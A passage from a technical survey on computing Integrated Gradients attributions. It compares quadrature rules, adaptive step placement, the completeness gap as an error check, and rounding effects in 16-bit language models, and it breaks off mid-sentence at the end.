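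Counting makes this plausible: a rule with $n$ points has $2n$ numbers to choose, $n$ positions and $n$ weights, and a polynomial of degree $2n - 1$ has $2n$ coefficients. The proof uses long division. Let $p$ be a polynomial of degree at most $2n - 1$ and $P_n$ the Legendre polynomial of degree $n$, moved to the interval from 0 to 1. Dividing gives

$$p(\alpha) = q(\alpha)\, P_n(\alpha) + r(\alpha),$$

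where the quotient $q$ and the remainder $r$ both have degree at most $n - 1$. By construction, the product of $P_n$ with any polynomial of lower degree integrates to zero. The integral of $p$ therefore equals the integral of $r$. At the chosen points $P_n$ is zero, so $p$ and $r$ have the same values there, and the rule gives the same result for both. The $n$ weights are the ones that make the rule exact for every polynomial of degree up to $n - 1$, which includes $r$. The rule is therefore exact for $p$ as well.

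No rule with $n$ points can be exact for every polynomial of degree $2n$. The product of the factors $(\alpha - \alpha_k)^2$ over all the points $\alpha_k$ is a polynomial of degree $2n$ with a positive integral, but it is zero at each $\alpha_k$, so the rule returns zero.

For functions that are not polynomials, the error depends on how well a polynomial can imitate them. On the interval from 0 to 1, it equals

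$$\frac{(n!)^4}{(2n+1)\,\big((2n)!\big)^3}\; h^{(2n)}(\xi),$$

where $h^{(2n)}$ is the derivative of order $2n$ and $\xi$ is some position on the line. *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) points out that the cubed factorial in the denominator soon dominates the other factors. The error then shrinks much faster than any fixed power of $1/n$, provided that the high derivatives stay moderate.

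Feng and colleagues tested Gauss–Legendre quadrature on their polynomial graph networks. For a network with four blocks, the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree at most 15, so eight points should integrate it exactly. With eight points, the sum of the scores matched the change in the target to within 32-bit rounding error. Ordinary IG and its trapezoidal and Simpson versions still had visible errors when they used few points. Ordinary transformers are not polynomial, so the quadrature is not guaranteed to be exact for them.

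### A sharp change along the line

A neural network's output often changes abruptly somewhere between the baseline and the input. To model this with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, let the target rise along the line as $\sigma(100(\alpha - 0.2))$. It rises from almost 0 to almost 1, with about 90% of the increase between $\alpha = 0.17$ and $\alpha = 0.23$. Its derivative has a narrow peak of height 25 and again integrates to 1.

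| Points | Left | Midpoint | Gauss–Legendre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.002 | 1.009 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 1.002 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

With four Gauss–Legendre points, the points nearest the peak are at 0.069 and 0.330, where the derivative is nearly zero. With five, one point falls at 0.231, on the side of the peak, where the derivative is 4.21. The weight there is 0.239, and the product happens to be close to 1. With six, the nearest point is at 0.169, and the result is worse.

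A user who tried only five points would get a nearly perfect total and have no reason to doubt it. Repeating the calculation with a slightly different number of points would show that the accuracy was a coincidence. The left rule, by contrast, overstates the integral fivefold with five points because one of them falls exactly at the top of the peak.

The logistic function's smoothness does not prevent this, because although it has derivatives of every order, they are extremely large. For five points, the error formula contains the tenth derivative of the peak, which reaches about $9 \times 10^{23}$, so the error bound is about $3 \times 10^{11}$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature has an advantage only once the points are close enough together to follow the sharpest change on the line. With 50 points it does slightly worse here than evenly spaced points, because its points are concentrated near the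 ends of the line, with wider gaps elsewhere.

### Exact integrals for piecewise-linear networks

Measuring the error of an approximation requires the exact integral. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed it for ReLU networks by finding every point on the line where the gradient changes.

They illustrate the search with a tiny network that scores loan applicants by age and income. The score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1.7 \times \text{age} + \text{income} + 3)$, with income in thousands of dollars. Take a 20-year-old earning $30,000 as the baseline and a 30-year-old earning $50,000 as the input. Along the line between them, the number inside the ReLU rises evenly from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along. Before that position the gradient is zero, and after it the gradient is −1.7 for age and 1 for income. The exact IG scores are

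$$\text{age: } 10 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1.7) = -11.33, \qquad \text{income: } 20 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 13.33.$$

They add up to 2, the full rise in the score.

In a network with several layers, the search proceeds layer by layer. Between two neighboring crossings, the inputs to the next layer change along a straight line, so the same calculation finds that layer's crossings, which divide the stretch further. In the worst case the number of stretches grows exponentially with the number of layers, but most ReLU units never switch along a given line.

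Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to three image classifiers for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a black image as the baseline. They compared the exact scores with those from the left rule, the usual choice at the time. As the paper that introduced IG recommends, they used enough points for the scores to add up to roughly the change in the target. The approximate scores were still wrong by 25%, 24% and 45% on average for the small, medium and large networks, respectively.

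They then increased the number of points until the scores came within 5% of the exact ones. Some images produced lucky results, for example very accurate scores with exactly five points and very poor ones with four or six. To exclude these, Sotoudeh and Thakur required the error to stay below 5% for up to five more points as well. The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points:

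| Network | Left | Right | Trapezoidal | Gradients for the exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 137 | 139 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 150 | 148 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 269 | 278 | 223 | 14,065 |

By these averages, the trapezoidal rule needed 33%, 39% and 17% fewer points than the left rule. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend it for this reason, although it was less accurate than the left and right rules on some images for each network.

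The gain is smaller than the step from $1/m$ to $1/m^2$ suggests. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps from one constant value to another, and evenly spaced points can locate each jump only to within one interval. Every rule in the table therefore has an error of order $1/m$ at the jumps. The trapezoidal rule removes only the error from the difference between the gradients at the two ends of the line. A transformer with smooth activation functions has no such jumps, so it could benefit more from a better rule if the points are close enough together to follow the gradient's sharpest changes.

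### Putting points where the output changes

Evenly spaced points waste gradient evaluations on parts of the path where the model's output barely changes. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, observed this in the image classifier InceptionV3. When they brightened one photograph from black, the probability of the correct class was 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and 0.89 at the end.

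Their method first divides the line into a few equal intervals, runs a forward pass at each boundary and records how much the probability changes across each interval. It then distributes the $m$ points among the intervals in proportion to the square root of that change, spaces them evenly within each interval and adds up the results.

Suppose four intervals have changes of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing 60 points in proportion to the square roots of these changes (0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1) gives 32, 16, 8 and 4 points. Dividing them in proportion to the changes themselves would give about 45, 11, 3 and 1. Bhat and Raychowdhury tried this second method and found that the intervals with small changes received too few points.

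For the logistic example with four intervals and 20 points, the square-root allocation puts 18 points in the first quarter of the line and 2 in the second. With the midpoint rule inside each interval, the result is 0.99, compared with 0.71 when the 20 midpoints are spread evenly. The square-root allocation requires five extra forward passes and no extra backward passes.

On InceptionV3, the method reached the same completeness gap as evenly spaced points 2.6 to 3.6 times faster, with the largest gain at the strictest tolerance. The first stage took 0.2% to 3.2% of the total time. Using more than eight intervals made the result worse because some received almost no points. The method also places too few points in an interval where the output rises and falls again, because the change between the interval's boundaries is close to zero even though the gradients in it are large.

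Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, choose the points by minimizing an error bound instead. Their method, RiemannOpt, starts from the left rule with points at any spacing. Near a point $\alpha_k$, the gradient is approximately $h(\alpha_k) + (\alpha - \alpha_k)\, h'(\alpha_k)$. The left rule keeps only the constant term. Integrating the missing term over each interval and adding up the absolute values gives the approximate bound

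$$|\text{error}| \lesssim \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |h'(\alpha_k)|\, (\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2.$$

Intervals should therefore be shorter where the gradient changes quickly. When there are many points, the bound is smallest if their density is proportional to $\sqrt{|h'|}$. This result gives a reason for a square root in Bhat and Raychowdhury's allocation, although they measure the change in the output and the bound depends on the change in the gradient.

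Swain and Singhi estimate the average $|h'|$ once per model, from 128 gradients on each of 200 images. They then search for the points that minimize the bound and use those points for all other images. In InceptionV3 the gradient changed fastest at about $\alpha = 0.1$, where the picture becomes bright enough for the model to recognize. The curves looked similar from image to image, which they attribute to the path and the training procedure.

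They tested the points on about 40,000 images. The table gives the relative error of the summed scores:

| Points | Evenly spaced | RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

Swain and Singhi report savings of up to a factor of four, but that figure is for a variant of IG that sharpens a blurred image. For ordinary IG, RiemannOpt with 16 points was slightly less accurate than 32 evenly spaced points, so it saved less than half of the gradients. At 128 points it made practically no difference. Swain and Singhi also compared it only with existing implementations of each method, and the midpoint rule might achieve part of the same gain without any preparation.

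Numerical analysts have long used adaptive quadrature, which adds points during the calculation where the estimated error is too large. *Neural Network Path Optimization for Finding Transition States* (2026), a chemistry paper, applies it to integrals of gradient vectors. The algorithm evaluates the integrand at seven points inside each interval and at both ends. Two rules of different accuracy, called a Gauss–Kronrod pair, share these points, and the difference between their results is used to estimate the error. The algorithm halves every interval whose estimated error is too large and repeats the process on each half. It evaluates the new points in batches that fit into the GPU's free memory.

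The same approach could compute IG without changing the integral, but it can underestimate its error. If it started with the whole line as one interval, the two rules would give 0.004 and 0.007 for the logistic example. Their close agreement would suggest a tiny error, although the correct answer is 1. Starting with several intervals reduces this risk, and comparing the total with the change in the target would reveal the mistake.

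### Different weights can mean a different method

The rules so far all approximate the same integral, but some related methods change it. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by the slope of the target along the line. Gradients from flat stretches then contribute almost nothing, and those from the stretch that determines the model's decision dominate.

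Because this stretch is often short, Walker and colleagues combine IDG with adaptive sampling. They run forward passes at evenly spaced positions, usually 50, then distribute 50 gradient points among the intervals in proportion to how much the target grows in each. In one example, 31 of the 50 points fell in the first fifth of the line, and the picture looked as good as one from 600 evenly spaced points.

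For ordinary IG, adaptive sampling helped much less. Walker and colleagues tested both methods with the image classifier ResNet101, using an insertion score that measures how quickly the model recognizes an image as the highest-scoring pixels are added:

| Method | Evenly spaced | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.513 | 0.532 |
| IDG | 0.546 | 0.586 |

They conclude that the extra weighting matters more than the placement of the points. But an insertion score measures whether the highlighted pixels are useful to the model, and is weak evidence of how accurately a rule computes the integral.

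IDG scores also have a different total from IG scores because, by definition, they add up to the integral of the squared slope. For $F(x) = 2x$, with baseline 0 and input 1, the slope is 2 everywhere and the only score is 4, although the function rises by 2. This conflicts with Walker and colleagues' argument that IDG keeps the axioms of IG, including completeness, for targets that never decrease along the line.

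Kamalov and colleagues instead average IG over baselines spread evenly along the line, and prove that this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each position by $\alpha$. The scores then add up to the target's value at the input minus its average along the line. In a model of random gradient noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third. But for a linear function the scores halve, so the noise becomes about 15% larger relative to the score. Neither change makes the estimate of the original integral more accurate.

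### Language models

Bhat and Raychowdhury, Swain and Singhi, and Walker and colleagues all tested their methods on image classifiers. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this kind of point placement on a generative language model. Evenly spaced points are still in use. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which looks for the parts of a language model responsible for particular tasks, averages gradients with the left rule on a line between two prompts.

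The closest experiment distributes points among baselines. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) explain how uncertain a language model is about its answers to multiple-choice questions. For one question, they computed IG on the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 from 128 reference prompts, with additional points for five of them. They did not concentrate points where the output changed most along each line.

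They also sampled reference prompts and positions at random. On four test questions, taking more samples left the order of the tokens almost unchanged, with a median rank correlation of 0.995, but the scores differed by a median of 16%. Ranking the tokens may therefore require fewer points than estimating their scores accurately.

There is a reason to expect a sharp change near an all-zero baseline. Many current language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, divide each vector by its root-mean-square size before every layer. A small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If an embedding has size $s$, its size at position $\alpha$ after this step is

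$$\frac{\alpha s}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

With $s = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, for example, the result is 0.53 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.99 at $\alpha = 1$, so more than half of the change in the first layer's input happens in the first tenth of the line. The target may not follow the same curve, because later layers also receive the original embedding through a separate connection. A few forward passes along the line would show where the target changes.

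*Jacobian Scopes* found that averaging gradients along the line made attributions for language models worse. Its explanation is that the embeddings on part of the line no longer resemble real text. Placing more points on that part would compute its contribution more precisely but would not make it more meaningful.

For an attribution matrix, the placement of points also affects how many forward passes are needed. The probabilities of different output tokens can change at different positions on the line. Bhat and Raychowdhury's method would then choose different points for each token, and the tokens could no longer share forward passes. In the earlier example with a 100-token answer, this would almost double the work at the same step count, so the method would have to cut the number of points nearly in half to avoid increasing the total work. A fixed set of points for the whole model, as in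 RiemannOpt, would let the tokens continue to share forward passes.

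## The completeness gap as a check on the approximation

A good quadrature rule reduces the error in the scores, but users still need to know how much error remains. Completeness offers a cheap check. Exact IG scores add up to the change in the target, so approximate scores should come close to it. If $\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i$ is the computed score of coordinate $i$, the completeness gap is

$$\delta = \sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big).$$

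Captum calls this number the convergence delta and keeps its sign, while Feng and colleagues use its absolute value. The relative gap is $|\delta|$ divided by $|F(x) - F(x')|$. If the scores add up to 6.0 and the log-probability rises by 6.2, the gap is −0.2 and the relative gap is about 3%. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) recommend a relative gap of at most 5%. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, still refers to this limit.

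Computing the gap takes two extra forward passes, which add about 2% to the arithmetic with 50 steps. The trapezoidal rule already runs the model at the baseline and the input, so it needs no extra passes. When the rows of an attribution matrix share a baseline, the same two passes give the change in every output token's target.

### From a small gap to accurate scores

Many users choose the step count by the gap alone. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) did so for four generative language models, on the grounds that "lower values indicate more stable and accurate attribution calculations". The reasoning behind this practice has three steps:

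1. The gap is small.
2. Therefore the approximation of the summed integral is accurate.
3. Therefore each token's score is accurate.

Feng and colleagues prove that step 2 follows from step 1. As before, let $g(\alpha)$ be the target's value along the line. Adding up the approximate scores and changing the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha_k(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g'(\alpha_k).$$

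The last expression is the quadrature rule applied to $g'$. The exact integral of $g'$ is $F(x) - F(x')$, so

$$\delta = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g'(\alpha_k) - \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

The gap is therefore exactly the quadrature error of the summed integral. Feng and colleagues state the theorem for the right Riemann sum and a continuously differentiable $F$, but the same proof works for any rule that uses the same points and weights for all coordinates. The proof assumes exact arithmetic.

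Step 3 does not follow. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 scores, each with its own error, and the gap measures only the sum of those errors, so errors of +1 and −1 on two tokens cancel out.

### Wrong scores with a gap of zero

A function of two inputs shows how badly this can go wrong. Let

$$F(x, y) = x + y + \varphi\!\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right)(x - y), \qquad \varphi(\alpha) = 5\alpha^4,$$

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the line, so $x - y$ is zero there and the partial derivatives are

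$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} = 1 + \varphi(\alpha), \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} = 1 - \varphi(\alpha).$$

The integral of $\varphi$ from 0 to 1 is 1, so the exact scores are 2 and 0. The right Riemann sum overestimates this integral, which raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount:

| Points | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 0 |
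| 3 | 3.02 | −1.02 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.46 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Exact | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With three points, $y$ appears to have lowered the output, although its true score is zero. Forward passes along the line would not reveal the problem either, because the target rises linearly, as $2\alpha$, which would suggest that a single gradient is enough.

Captum's documentation page *Integrated Gradients* includes a milder case, which uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ with a baseline of zero, an input of (5, 2) and 100 steps. The function is zero on the first third of the line from baseline to input and then rises to 2, so the exact scores are $5 \times \frac{2}{3} = 3.3333$ and $-2 \times \frac{2}{3} = -1.3333$. The printed scores are 3.3428 and −1.3371, with a gap of 0.0057. The gap is smaller than the first score's error of 0.0095 because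 the second score's error partly cancels it.

The same cancellation can occur in image classifiers. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) plots the gradients along the line from a black image to a photograph. Beyond $\alpha = 0.3$, the summed derivative is close to zero, but the gradients remain large. The pixel scores continue to change there while their total barely changes, so the gap cannot detect errors that only shift credit between pixels. *IDGI* (2023) similarly finds that each step includes a direction that changes the scores but contributes nothing to the output. Cancellation may also help explain why Sotoudeh and Thakur found errors of 25% to 45% in scores that added up to roughly the right total.

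The gap is still useful because a large one proves that the scores are wrong. The absolute errors of the individual scores add up to at least the size of the gap, $|\delta|$. The gap also exposes mistakes that affect all scores in the same way, such as the wrong trapezoidal weights in Seldon's module.

### Comparing the scores themselves

A more direct test is to double the number of points and compare the two sets of scores. In the two-input example, going from three to six points changes the scores from (3.02, −1.02) to (2.46, −0.46), a change of 31% of the second vector's length, while the gap is zero both times. For a rule whose error is proportional to $1/m$, the change from doubling also roughly estimates the remaining error. Here the first score changes by 0.55 and is still off by 0.46.

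Doubling the number of points takes fewer new gradients with some rules than with others. A right Riemann sum with $2m$ points includes all the points of the sum with $m$, so the software only has to compute $m$ new gradients. The trapezoidal rule also allows this reuse if the user halves every interval. Gauss–Legendre points change almost completely with $m$, so running the rule with $m$ points and then with $2m$ takes $3m$ gradients in total.

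Changing the rule can take even less computation. The left and right rules share all their points except the two ends of the line, so computing both takes $m + 1$ gradients. With three points in the two-input example, the left rule gives (1.35, 0.65) and the right rule gives (3.02, −1.02), a difference that clearly warns that the approximation is inaccurate.

These comparisons can miss errors that the gap reveals. If the target jumps between two neighboring points, both rules may miss the jump and give scores near zero, but the gap will be almost as large as the jump. Users therefore need both checks. Even together, the checks cannot detect a narrow peak that falls between the points and shifts credit from one token to another without changing the total.

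Some researchers compare their scores with scores computed using a large fixed number of steps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measured the mean absolute difference from 300-step scores on the image classifier AlexNet and settled on 128 steps. This check is reliable only if the reference scores are accurate. GNN-VIEW treats its 64-step scores for a hurricane forecast as the ground truth because they account for 99.99% of the change in the prediction, but that inference relies on the faulty step 3. Its comparison of scores at $m$ and $2m$ steps is better evidence. The scores correlated well from four steps onward, even though the relative gap at four steps sometimes exceeded 5%.

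Rankings stabilize with fewer steps than scores do. In the two-input example, $x$ ranks above $y$ at every step count, including one. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which scores visual concepts in image classifiers, found a rank correlation above 0.998 between 20 and 300 steps. But scores can still be inaccurate when the ranking is stable. In the sampling test by Achara and colleagues, an all-zero baseline gave a median rank correlation of 0.984, while the scores differed by a median of 34%. The median completeness gap was 0.64, for a target that ranges only from 0 to 1.

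| Check | Extra computation after $m$ points | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness gap | 2 forward passes at most | Errors that cancel between tokens |
| Left against right rule | 1 gradient | Narrow peaks between the points |
| Doubling, right or trapezoidal rule | about $m$ gradients | Narrow peaks between the points |
| Doubling, Gauss–Legendre | $2m$ gradients | Narrow peaks between the points |
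| Comparing rankings after doubling | same as doubling | Wrong values in the right order |

A user who only wants the five most important words can stop adding integration steps once the ranking is stable. A user who wants to know how much a word contributed, or whether it raised or lowered the output, needs the scores themselves to be stable.

### Rounding errors in large models

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but large models usually run in 16-bit formats. The most common one, bfloat16, has a relative rounding error of about $2^{-8}$, or 0.4%, the figure used in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026). Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so storing a token's raw output score of about 20 can change it by up to 0.06. That is 1% of the change if the log-probability rises by 6.2 from baseline to input, but more than half of it if the rise is only 0.1. More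 integration steps do not reduce this error, because it is in the two target values used to compute the gap.

Rounding also affects the points on the line. With 1,000 steps from an all-zero baseline, each embedding value changes by only 0.1% of its final size between points, so near the real input, four to eight neighboring points round to the same bfloat16 value. Long sums also introduce error because 256 + 1 equals 256 in bfloat16. Software should do the interpolation and the additions in 32-bit arithmetic even if the model runs in 16 bits.

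The gradients can be much less accurate than the outputs. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compares 16-bit and 32-bit gradients in Google's Gemma-4 models with 12 and 31 billion parameters. On long prompts, the two versions had a cosine similarity near 0 in the lowest third of the layers, so they pointed in unrelated directions. This happened with both text and images, and with both full-precision and 4-bit weights. Short prompts and the model Qwen3.8-27B were much less affected.

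That experiment measured gradients for fine-tuning weights, but IG's backward passes go through the same layers to reach the embeddings. Gemma-4's token scores may therefore be unreliable on long prompts, no matter how many steps are used. Comparing $m$ with $2m$ steps in the same format might not reveal the problem if both runs share the same rounding errors. A better test is to recompute the gradients at a few points in 32-bit arithmetic.

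Even 32-bit gradients were sensitive to noise in this case. On image prompts, adding noise of $10^{-4}$ to the calculation left only three of ten gradients with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the original. The paper therefore recommends repairing the ill-conditioned computation instead of only adding precision.

Rounding the weights to four bits changes the function $F$, so IG computes attributions for the compressed model. Completeness holds for that model too, so the gap can be zero even if IG would give different scores on the original model.

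Precision can also change the answer the user wants to explain. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran language models in two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16. The formats produced different raw scores and often different answers. Outside the Qwen family, the answers first differed after a median of 34 to 50 tokens, depending on the model. In 32-bit arithmetic, all the answers agreed. A user who switches to 32 bits for IG should therefore keep the original answer rather than regenerate it.

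Smaller effects need more numerical precision. *Commutator Memory* (2026), which measures small differences in a model's loss, keeps the model in bfloat16 for a difference of about 0.007 but runs the whole experiment in 32 bits for one of about 0.0001. The same rule suits the completeness gap. Numerical range can also matter. Achara and colleagues report a calculation on Llama 2 that produced infinite or undefined values in float16 but worked in bfloat16, which can represent much larger numbers.

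### Small changes in the target and sums over output tokens

The relative gap becomes misleading when the target hardly changes. After "New" in an answer about New York, the model may give "York" nearly the same probability with or without the prompt. If the log-probability rises by 0.01 and the scores add up to 0.03, the relative gap is 200%. The same absolute gap of 0.02 would be 0.3% of a rise of 6.2.

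For a log-probability target, an absolute gap of 0.05 means that the ratio implied by the scores between the token's probabilities at the input and the baseline is off by a factor of $e^{0.05}$, or about 5%. It is reasonable to accept a gap below either 0.05 or 5% of the change in the target.

With a summed target, gaps can also cancel between output tokens. If one token's scores add up to 0.5 too much and another's to 0.5 too little, the gap for the whole answer is zero. A user who computed only the summed target cannot recover the separate gaps. For an attribution matrix, the software should check each row's gap before adding the rows. This matters most if the user adds absolute scores, as *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* does over the tokens of an answer, because errors of opposite sign no longer cancel.

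Achara and colleagues also check the completeness gap for each of the 128 reference prompts they use as baselines before averaging IG over them. The mean gap was 0.004 and the largest was 0.025.

### When more steps do not close the gap

A Captum user reported on GitHub that, for a few texts, IG on a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model, did not converge even with many steps, but did after the user swapped the input and the baseline. With 300 steps, the gap was −0.001 in one direction and 0.387 in the other, and using 900 steps changed neither. In the posted code, the small gap belongs to the original direction, which contradicts the user's description, but the gaps still differed between the two directions.

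For exact IG, swapping the input and baseline only reverses the sign of every score, because the line contains the same points and each factor $x_i - x'_i$ changes sign. The same is true of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, Captum's default, because its points and weights are symmetric around the middle of the line. Swapping does turn the left rule into the right rule and vice versa, but for a smooth function the difference between their results should shrink to about a third when the number of steps triples. The quadrature rule was therefore probably not the cause.

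One possible explanation is the attention mask, which marks the positions the model should ignore. The user supplied separate masks for the input and the baseline. If the masks differed, the software may have computed all the gradients with one mask and the baseline's target with the other. The scores would then add up to a different change in output from the one used to calculate the gap, regardless of the number of steps.

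Achara and colleagues measured how much preparing a baseline for IG can change the effect being explained. They asked how adding a test result to a fictional medical case affects a model's uncertainty, using the case without the result as the baseline. When the model processed both texts normally, the result reduced its uncertainty by 0.479. IG requires both texts to have the same length, so they aligned the baseline with the input and applied the input's mask. With this baseline, the result increased uncertainty by 0.003. IG's attributions summed to this increase with a gap of only 0.00001, but Achara and colleagues had set out to explain the reduction. They recommend evaluating the baseline both normally and after alignment and masking before running IG.

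Jumps in the target, which can occur in mixture-of-experts models, also leave a gap that more steps cannot close. If the log-probability jumps by 0.4, the gap levels off near 0.4.

### A stopping procedure

*The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing the step count separately for each text, and suggests increasing it in powers of two until the gap settles. Its experiments on BERT and RoBERTa, two older text models, show why a single small gap is not enough to choose a step count. The relative gap often rose and fell as steps were added, and for some texts it still exceeded 700% at 5,000 steps. For one text it was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870, because only the 870-step run sampled a narrow peak in the gradient. The errors were concentrated on a few words and visibly changed the explanation.

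Combining their approach with a comparison of the scores gives the following procedure:

1. Fix the answer, baseline, attention mask and number format. Check a few gradients in 32-bit arithmetic.
2. Apply the trapezoidal rule with 16 intervals, which takes 17 gradients. The forward passes at the two ends also give the change in the target.
3. Halve every interval and compute gradients only at the new points. The new scores are the average of the old ones and the midpoint rule's scores on the old intervals.
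4. Compare the new scores with the old ones and compute the gap for each output token.
5. Stop when the scores have changed by less than 10% and the gap has stayed within its tolerance in two consecutive rounds. If this does not happen before a chosen limit, report that the scores have not converged.

The 10% limit comes from Achara and colleagues, who also require a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the two sets of scores. They describe such thresholds as practical choices, not guarantees. Requiring two rounds guards against passing by chance, but if 32 intervals would have been enough, the procedure still continues to 128 and does about four times the necessary work.

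Stopping at 128 intervals takes 129 forward and 129 backward passes in total, because each round reuses the earlier gradients. Running Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 16, 32, 64 and 128 points would take 240 of each, plus two forward passes for the gap. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 100-token answer, the trapezoidal procedure with a summed target would take about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations, 258 times as many as generating the answer. The full attribution matrix would take 129 shared forward passes and up to 12,900 backward passes. Rows that meet the criteria early need no further backward passes.

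## How many steps language models need

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation system because the network was highly nonlinear. None of the networks in that paper was a transformer.

Later work still relies on these numbers. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* used 300 steps as its reference because 300 was the top of the 2017 range. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) gives a reference range of 20 to 1,000 steps for transformers, which matches the lowest and highest numbers in the 2017 paper. It adds that the right number depends largely on the application.

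The range of 20 to 1,000 steps is too wide for planning a compute budget. For a summed target, 20 steps take about 40 times as many operations as generating the answer, and 1,000 steps take about 2,000 times as many. For the full attribution matrix of the 100-token answer in the earlier example, the same step counts take roughly 1,900 to 96,000 times as many operations as generating the answer, even with shared forward passes.

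### What sets the number

If the target is linear along the line, the gradient is constant and one step gives the exact result. More steps are needed only when the gradient changes, and the number depends mostly on its sharpest change.

Suppose the target rises once, somewhere in the middle of the line, along the logistic curve $\sigma(k(\alpha - c))$. With $m$ evenly spaced points, the largest relative error in the total is approximately

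$$\frac{2z}{\sinh z}, \qquad z = \frac{2\pi^2 m}{k}.$$

The hyperbolic sine, $\sinh z$, grows almost exactly like $e^z/2$, so the error shrinks exponentially once the points are close enough together. The table gives the number of points that keeps the error below 5% or 1%, wherever the rise is located between the points.

| Part of the line with 90% of the rise | Points for 5% | Points for 1% |
|---|---|---|
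| 20% | 10 | 13 |
| 6% | 31 | 41 |
| 1% | 186 | 242 |
| 0.2% | about 930 | about 1,210 |

An error of 5% requires about two points in the part of the line where 90% of the rise occurs. A rise a tenth as wide therefore requires ten times as many points along the line, while reducing the error from 5% to 1% requires only 30% more. By this estimate, 20 steps are enough for a 5% error if the rise covers at least a tenth of the line.

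Reaching a given accuracy takes more steps when the rise is steepest at one end of the line. In the earlier normalization example, the size of the first layer's input rises from 0 to 0.99 and is steepest at the all-zero baseline. The right Riemann sum with 20 points gives 0.83, which is 16% too low. It would need 64 points for an error of 5% and about 320 for 1%. The trapezoidal rule with the same spacing is practically exact and needs only one extra gradient.

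Both calculations concern the total, and the scores of single inputs may need more steps to settle. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the change in an image classifier's output among pathways through the network. On 1,012 images, the completeness gap was below 1% of the change in output at 8 steps. The lists of the most important pathways needed more steps to settle. At 64 steps, they overlapped by more than 90% with the 512-step lists for the vast majority of images.

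Some models need very few steps even so. *GNN-VIEW* recommends eight for its weather model when the user has a local GPU.

### The flat part of the line

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether most of the attribution comes from the part of the line where the target rises. They used three image classifiers and 2,500 photographs. The target was the logit of the correct class, which is its raw score before softmax. They found the position where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, then computed IG separately on either side of it, using 200 points for the whole line.

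| Classifier | Position of the split | Absolute scores, flat part relative to rising part |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 |

By completeness, the scores from the flat part add up to only 10% of the change in the logit. Their absolute values were still larger than those from the rising part, but positive and negative scores canceled in the sum. In Inception-v3, the complete IG scores had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the scores from the flat part and 0.63 with those from the rising part.

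Using only enough steps to capture the rise can therefore leave the individual scores inaccurate. Miglani and colleagues suggest leaving out the flat part. This made the pixel ranking more faithful in their test, which compared removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked first. The difference between the two curves grew from 0.249 to 0.284 for Inception-v3. With the same spacing between points, the shorter line would need only about 56 of the 200 points. But the resulting scores add up to 90% of the change and differ substantially from IG's, so this is a different method rather than a faster way to compute IG.

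The choice of target also affects which part of the line matters. If $p$ is the probability of the explained token, the gradient of its logit enters the gradient of the target with these weights:

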